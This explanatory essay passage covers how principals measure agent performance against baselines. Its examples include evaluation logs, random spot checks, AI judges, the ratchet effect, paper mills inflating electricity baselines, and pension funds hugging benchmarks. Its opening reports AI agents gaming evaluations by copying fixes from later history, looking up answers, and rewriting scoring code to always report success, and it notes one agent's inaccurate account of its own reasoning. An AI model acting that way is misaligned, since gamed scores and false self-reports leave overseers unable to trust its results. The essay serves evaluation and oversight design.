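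Logs can expose successes that the agent did not earn but that would look like skill from the final score alone. Evaluators have seen agents copy a bug fix from the project's later history, find the answers to security puzzles on blogs, and rewrite the scoring code to always report success.

They can also keep an agent from being failed unfairly. A scoring bug in one set of tests understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On a simulated airline help desk, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had cut the measured reliability of leading agents by almost half. The researchers counted an agent as reliable on a task only if it succeeded in all five attempts.

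Reading logs takes time, over 100 hours for a handful of runs in the shadow evaluations. An agent's account of its own reasons may also be wrong, as Luna's was in the immigration study. Even a perfect log doesn't record what would have happened without the agent.

#### Checking a random sample

The principal can check a random sample of the agent's work instead of all of it. If 5% of the agent's claims of success are false, checking 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If 1% are false, the same chance requires 299 checks. The principal should draw the sample from the register, because a sample drawn from the agent's reports would miss any task the agent left out.

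The principal has to define success before checking anything. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, had AI judges assess recordings of two older agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, doing the same 300 web tasks. Claude led by 8.3 percentage points when they asked one judge whether each attempt had probably succeeded, but by 1.3 when they asked whether the recording supported a finding of success. More accurate references did not settle the size of the lead, which was 10.7 points according to human experts and 0.7 according to the benchmark's own automatic scoring.

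Once the principal has chosen a definition, a cheap AI judge can make a small human sample go further. Wang and colleagues had the judge assess every task and used human verdicts for only 50, covering both agents on each one:

estimated lead = human lead in the sample + β × (judge's lead on all tasks − judge's lead in the sample)

The second term corrects for a sample that happens to favour one agent, and β reflects how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Suppose human verdicts give one agent a 12-point lead in the sample, while the judge's verdicts give it a 10-point lead in the sample and a 6-point lead overall. The sample seems to contain too many tasks that suit that agent, so if β is 0.5, its estimated lead falls from 12 points to 10. If the judge always favours one agent by the same amount, the bias cancels in the subtraction.

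This reduced the average squared error by 17% to 37% compared with using the 50 human verdicts alone, but it identified the better agent with confidence in only 48% to 62% of samples, up from 41%. Fifty checked tasks are enough to expose an agent that often lies about its results, but often too few to choose between two agents of similar quality.

A principal who wants to know the difference between two agents should estimate it directly rather than correct each agent's score separately and then subtract. In one test, the judge had underrated both agents by about six points, so its estimate of the lead was off by only 0.7 points. Separate corrections brought both scores closer to the truth but left one too low and the other too high, which increased the error in the lead to 6.9 points.

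### The designs and the three errors

A principal can combine these designs, for example by running a holdout and checking a random sample of the outcomes in both groups.

| Design | False outcomes | Wrong baseline | Missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Remain unless the principal measures both groups | Removes the error on average, if the agent does not affect the holdout | Removes the error if every assigned case counts |
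| Parallel run | Come to light if a competent judge inspects the work | Removes the error if the second agent or professional is the real alternative | Remain if the agent chooses the tasks |
| Synthetic control | Remain | Reduces the error if the match holds after the start | Remain |
| Null control | Remain | Shows how much gain selection alone could produce | Allows for discarded attempts, if the null run makes as many |
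| Difference reward | Remain | Removes the error only if the default and the estimate of the team's result are right | Remain |
| Baseline fixed in advance | Remain | Prevents a choice based on results, but not a known bias | Remain |
| Register and complete logs | Often come to light | Reveal a change of baseline, but not the right one | Come to light if the agent cannot edit the register |
| Random spot checks | Come to light in proportion to their number | Remain | Come to light if the sample comes from the full register |

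## How a baseline set by someone else can still be gamed

Even when the principal writes the rule for a baseline, the agent may still supply the data or affect the comparison cases. The agent may also avoid anything that could leave it behind the baseline, even when the risk would be worth taking for the principal. If the principal brings in an outside assessor, the agent may control the assessor's pay or what the assessor sees.

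### Good work that raises the next target

Companies often base next year's target on this year's result. An agent that expects this has a reason to hold back, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs the reward for good results now against the harder targets they bring later.

Suppose a purchasing agent can save a company $100,000 a year with ordinary work, and another $20,000 with extra work that costs the agent $1,500. The contract adds 10 cents to the agent's fee for each dollar saved above the target and deducts 10 cents for each dollar below it. The target is $100,000 in the first year, and in the second year it is halfway between $100,000 and what the agent saved in the first.

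| When the agent does the extra work | Change in fee, year 1 | Change in fee, year 2 | Cost of the extra work | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Year 1 only | +$2,000 | −$1,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |
| Year 2 only | $0 | +$2,000 | $1,500 | +$500 |
| Both years | +$2,000 | +$1,000 | $3,000 | $0 |

The agent does best by waiting until the second year. The company loses $20,000 of savings in the first year. Savings then rise by $20,000 in the second, and the company may credit the agent with an improvement the agent could have made from the start. If the target stayed at $100,000, the agent would do the extra work in both years and gain $1,000.

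If b is the bonus per dollar saved and λ is the share of a change in results that passes into the next target, an extra dollar saved in the first year earns the agent b(1 − λ) over the two years. Here that is 5 cents, less than the 7.5 cents the extra work costs. In a longer relationship, the agent would earn a 10-cent bonus for a one-off saving of a dollar, then lose 5 cents to higher targets the next year, 2.5 cents the year after and so on, until almost none of the bonus remained.

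Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. A worker who has other offers does not have to accept a harder target. The effect is difficult to measure in real companies. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that the tests used in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

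A principal can avoid the ratchet by fixing the target for several years or by basing it on other agents' results. But a fixed target can become outdated, as the ten-year forecasts for forest projects did.

### Paper mills that raised their own baselines

From 2005, ISO New England, which runs the region's electricity grid, paid large users to use less power than normal at busy times. It calculated each payment from the difference between a baseline and the user's metered consumption. The baseline began as the user's average consumption over its first five working days in the programme. ISO New England then updated it using consumption on later days, except those on which it had accepted the user's offer to cut consumption. A user whose offers were always accepted could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

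Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, normally generated almost all its own electricity. During the five days in July 2007 that set its baseline, it turned down its generator and bought power from the grid instead. It then resumed normal generation, and the programme paid it for the difference in grid purchases as if it were a real reduction. Rumford accepted these facts in a settlement with the US energy regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement*, 2013). An energy consultant, Richard Silkman, had devised the plan. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether it was legitimate, and he and his firm told them it was.

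On each of the five days, another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, turned its generator down shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. and back up just after measurement ended at 6 p.m. The meter showed about 19 megawatts (MW) during those hours instead of the usual 16. Both mills then offered reductions almost every working day at the lowest permitted price, which kept their baselines high for about six months.

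| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the mill's own generation | 30–40 MW | 3 MW |
| Cost of buying the power instead | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Payments the mill received | $2.84 million | $379,000 |
| Total cost to electricity customers | $3.34 million | $446,000 |

The metered consumption was accurate, so the whole error was in the baseline. The grid operator had written the rule for setting the baseline, but the rule relied on data that the mills controlled.

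Lincoln admitted turning the generator down but denied that this was fraud. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), Lincoln argued that nobody had explained how to set a baseline, that no rule defined "normal" consumption, and that the generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations. FERC replied that Lincoln only had to run the mill as usual, and that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. It also pointed out that Lincoln had turned the generator down only during the hours used to set the baseline.

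Lincoln also argued that its generator was "pre-existing" demand response, so the baseline should show the mill without it. Lincoln did take 3 MW less from the grid than it would have without a generator. But the programme was meant to pay for changes in consumption, and Lincoln would have run the generator anyway. Without the programme, it would therefore have taken about 16 MW from the grid.

Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return its $2.84 million, but it was in bankruptcy, and FERC accepted $3.04 million in total. FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and return its $379,000, then sued when it did not pay. In April 2016 a federal court refused to dismiss the case and held that Lincoln had received fair notice, according to Troutman Energy Report's *U.S. District Court for Massachusetts Denies Motions to Dismiss FERC Penalty Enforcement* (2016). By then Lincoln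 was bankrupt too. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) gave the regulator claims for both sums in the bankruptcy but did not establish how much it would recover. Silkman and his firm settled in 2020 for about $1.5 million, according to FERC's list of penalties. Neither mill admitted fraud, and because of the settlements, no court had to decide whether there had been any.

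In February 2008 the grid operator more than doubled the minimum offer price so that offers would fail more often, allowing baselines to update. A longer measurement period would also have made the scheme more expensive, but not necessarily unprofitable. At the same daily cost, inflating a 60-day baseline would have cost Lincoln $120,000 and Rumford $1.44 million, less than each received. It is safer to base the baseline on records made before the agent knew they would be used for it, such as Lincoln's earlier meter readings, which would have shown its normal consumption.

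Even accurate records do not show who caused a reduction. In April 2026 FERC found that the energy-efficiency project of American Efficient and related companies "did not actually cause reductions in energy use". It ordered the companies to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty.

### Pension funds that stay close to the benchmark

An agent that can't change its baseline can still stay close to it. Australia's Your Future, Your Super (YFYS) reforms introduced a performance test in 2021 that gives pension funds a strong reason to do this. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, explains in its *Submission to the Treasury review of the YFYS performance test* (2024) that an official inquiry had found high fees and many members stuck in funds that kept underperforming.

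According to Morningstar's *2025 Your Future, Your Super performance test results*, the test typically compares ten years of returns, after fees, with a blend of indexes. A product fails if it trails the blend by more than 0.5 percentage points a year. The fund must then tell its members, and a product that fails twice in a row cannot accept new members.

Suppose one fund copies its benchmark so closely that the yearly difference in returns averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Another beats the benchmark by 0.5 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the first fund has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing a ten-year test, while the second has a chance of about 15%. The second fund earns more for its members on average, but its managers are much more likely to face the penalties.

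Conexus Institute (2023), which researches Australian pensions, argues that these consequences make it rational for trustees to ensure they are extremely likely to pass. If a purchasing agent would lose its contract the first time it paid more than the clerk, it would have the same reason to order from the clerk's usual suppliers.

The funds confirm that they take the test into account. In 2021 the investment chief of the pension fund HESTA said every fund was thinking about how to measure its tracking error, or how far its returns stray from the benchmark (Dastoor, *YFYS test will lead to 'herd mentality'*, 2021). Funds generally agree that the test affects what they buy, according to *Strengthening the Superannuation Performance Test* (2026), a submission from ASFA, the industry's main trade body. The funds nearest to failing have the least freedom. Investment in social housing, renewable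 energy and young companies suffers most, because the indexes represent them poorly.

This evidence comes from funds that would benefit from a gentler test, and their statements don't measure how much their portfolios changed. ASFA acknowledges that the test alone blocks few investments, and lists disclosure rules and uncertain energy policy as other obstacles. An analyst quoted in IO&C's *Fewer losers as super funds manage to the YFYS test* believes the test has a cost to the system but doubts anyone will ever demonstrate it empirically.

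The regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), argues that members have gained. Its deputy chair said nine underperforming default products had left the market and 800,000 members, with $39 billion in savings, had moved to better ones, according to Money Management's *APRA’s performance test sees 96 trustee directed products fail*. APRA (2026) reported that administration fees had continued to fall and that only 12 of 547 products failed that year's test.

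Leaving a persistently poor fund and paying lower fees are real benefits, although some of these changes might have happened without the test. The low number of failures is weaker evidence of benefit, because a fund can pass by copying its benchmark and some of the worst products have closed.

The benchmark also depends partly on the fund. The test weights the indexes by the fund's own target mix of assets, so a fund that chooses a poor mix and follows it closely will pass. Industry Super Australia (2023), which represented not-for-profit funds, claimed there was "ample evidence of gaming when funds select benchmarks and set fees".

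In May 2026 the government began consulting on changes, and MinterEllison's *Proposed changes to the Superannuation Performance Test* (2026) describes one option that would judge funds against a reference portfolio after adjusting for risk. This could bring the choice of assets into the test, much as CalPERS's new benchmark does. ASFA objects that funds would copy the reference portfolio instead, and that measured volatility misses the risk of a sudden permanent loss. The second objection is sound, because a hidden bet can show low volatility for years.

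Another option would compare "emerging" assets, such as venture capital, with inflation plus a fixed margin. Suppose the infrastructure index returns 9% and the new target is 6%. A fund that reclassified 5% of its portfolio from infrastructure to emerging assets would lower its benchmark by 0.15 points a year, almost a third of the margin for failure, without buying or selling anything. ASFA suggests preventing this by allowing only newly bought assets in the category. But it also wants funds to decide asset by asset whether to use the category, which would again let them choose between baselines.

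### Agents that change the comparison group

When an agent also affects the cases in a randomised holdout, the measured gain combines two effects:

measured gain = effect on the agent's own cases − effect on the holdout

Suppose 1,000 patients are competing for 400 appointments, and a random half of the patients get an AI agent that books for them. Without the agent, 200 patients in each group would have got an appointment. The agent books faster than people do, so its users get 300 appointments and the other patients get 100.

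At another company, an AI agent answers half of all customer questions and rewrites the help pages that everyone reads. The new pages also help customers in the holdout group, whose questions the agent doesn't answer.

| | Success without the agent | Success in the agent's group | Success in the holdout | Measured gain | Effect on the agent's own cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce appointments | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 20 points |
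| Shared help pages | 60% | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 15 points |

The holdout doubles the apparent benefit of the booking agent and makes the help agent's benefit look two-thirds smaller than it is. The total number of appointments has not changed, so the booking agent has only moved them from one group of patients to the other. If every patient had a booking agent, patients would gain nothing on average.

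Both effects have occurred in large trials. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied a French job-search scheme that made young graduates more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of other job seekers in the same area. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) found the opposite pattern when Kenyan schools gave pupils deworming drugs. Pupils who did not take the drugs also had fewer infections, so comparing them with treated classmates would have understated the benefit.

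The French researchers could detect the displacement because they randomised twice. They first randomly set the share of jobseekers who would be offered help in each area, with none in some areas, and then randomly chose the individuals. A principal could similarly keep the booking agent out of some towns and measure the 40% success rate among patients there, which could not be measured from the holdout.

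Randomising whole places requires more cases, because people in the same place tend to have similar results. With m cases in each place and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each clinic has 100 patients and the correlation is 0.05, that factor is about 6. Detecting a 10-point gain would then take about 2,300 patients per group instead of 384, or 23 clinics with the agent and 23 without. The comparison still fails if the agent books appointments for its users at the other clinics.

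### Assessors who depend on the company they assess

An assessor may know that a baseline is wrong and still have a reason to accept it. Suppose an auditor expects to make $2,000 a year in profit from a client for ten more years, and an unfavourable report would carry a 50% chance of losing that client. An honest unfavourable report would then cost the auditor $10,000 on average. If inspectors catch one false report in five, the penalty must exceed $50,000 for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

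The company that enrolled Lincoln in the electricity programme kept 15% of the payments, so it earned more when the reported reduction was larger. It warned customers that some baselines might be inflated, but only after Lincoln had been receiving payments for almost six months. The grid operator's market monitors referred the matter to FERC.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly selected some factories and assigned auditors to them at random. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat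 some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy.

The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most. The experiment also dealt with quantities that a second team could remeasure. Nobody can remeasure a counterfactual, so an assessor who estimates one has more room to be lenient without anyone noticing.

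The possible reforms address different kinds of dependence:

| Reform | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the assessor | The company hiring whoever is most lenient | Influence through fees or access, if the company still controls them |
| Companies pay into a common fund | The company rewarding a favourable report or withholding payment for a bad one | Pressure on whoever manages the fund |
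| The assessor has a right to publish | The company suppressing unwelcome findings | The company refusing access next time |

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect the auditors of US public companies and funded it through a levy on those companies. But the companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the act added an independent check without removing the auditors' dependence on their clients. The act also keeps the board's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives the firm a reason to improve, but the public doesn't see the criticisms in the meantime.

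AI companies have a legitimate interest in protecting technical secrets, so an unlimited right to publish would probably lead some of them to refuse assessments. Anthropic made its own redactions to METR's assessment, but a contract could instead let the company request redactions and have a third party decide whether to make them.

Assessors could still be denied access even if they were assigned, paid from a pooled fund and allowed to publish. FERC's investigators had legal powers and obtained meter data and sworn testimony from the mills' staff. METR could study Anthropic only because the company let it in.
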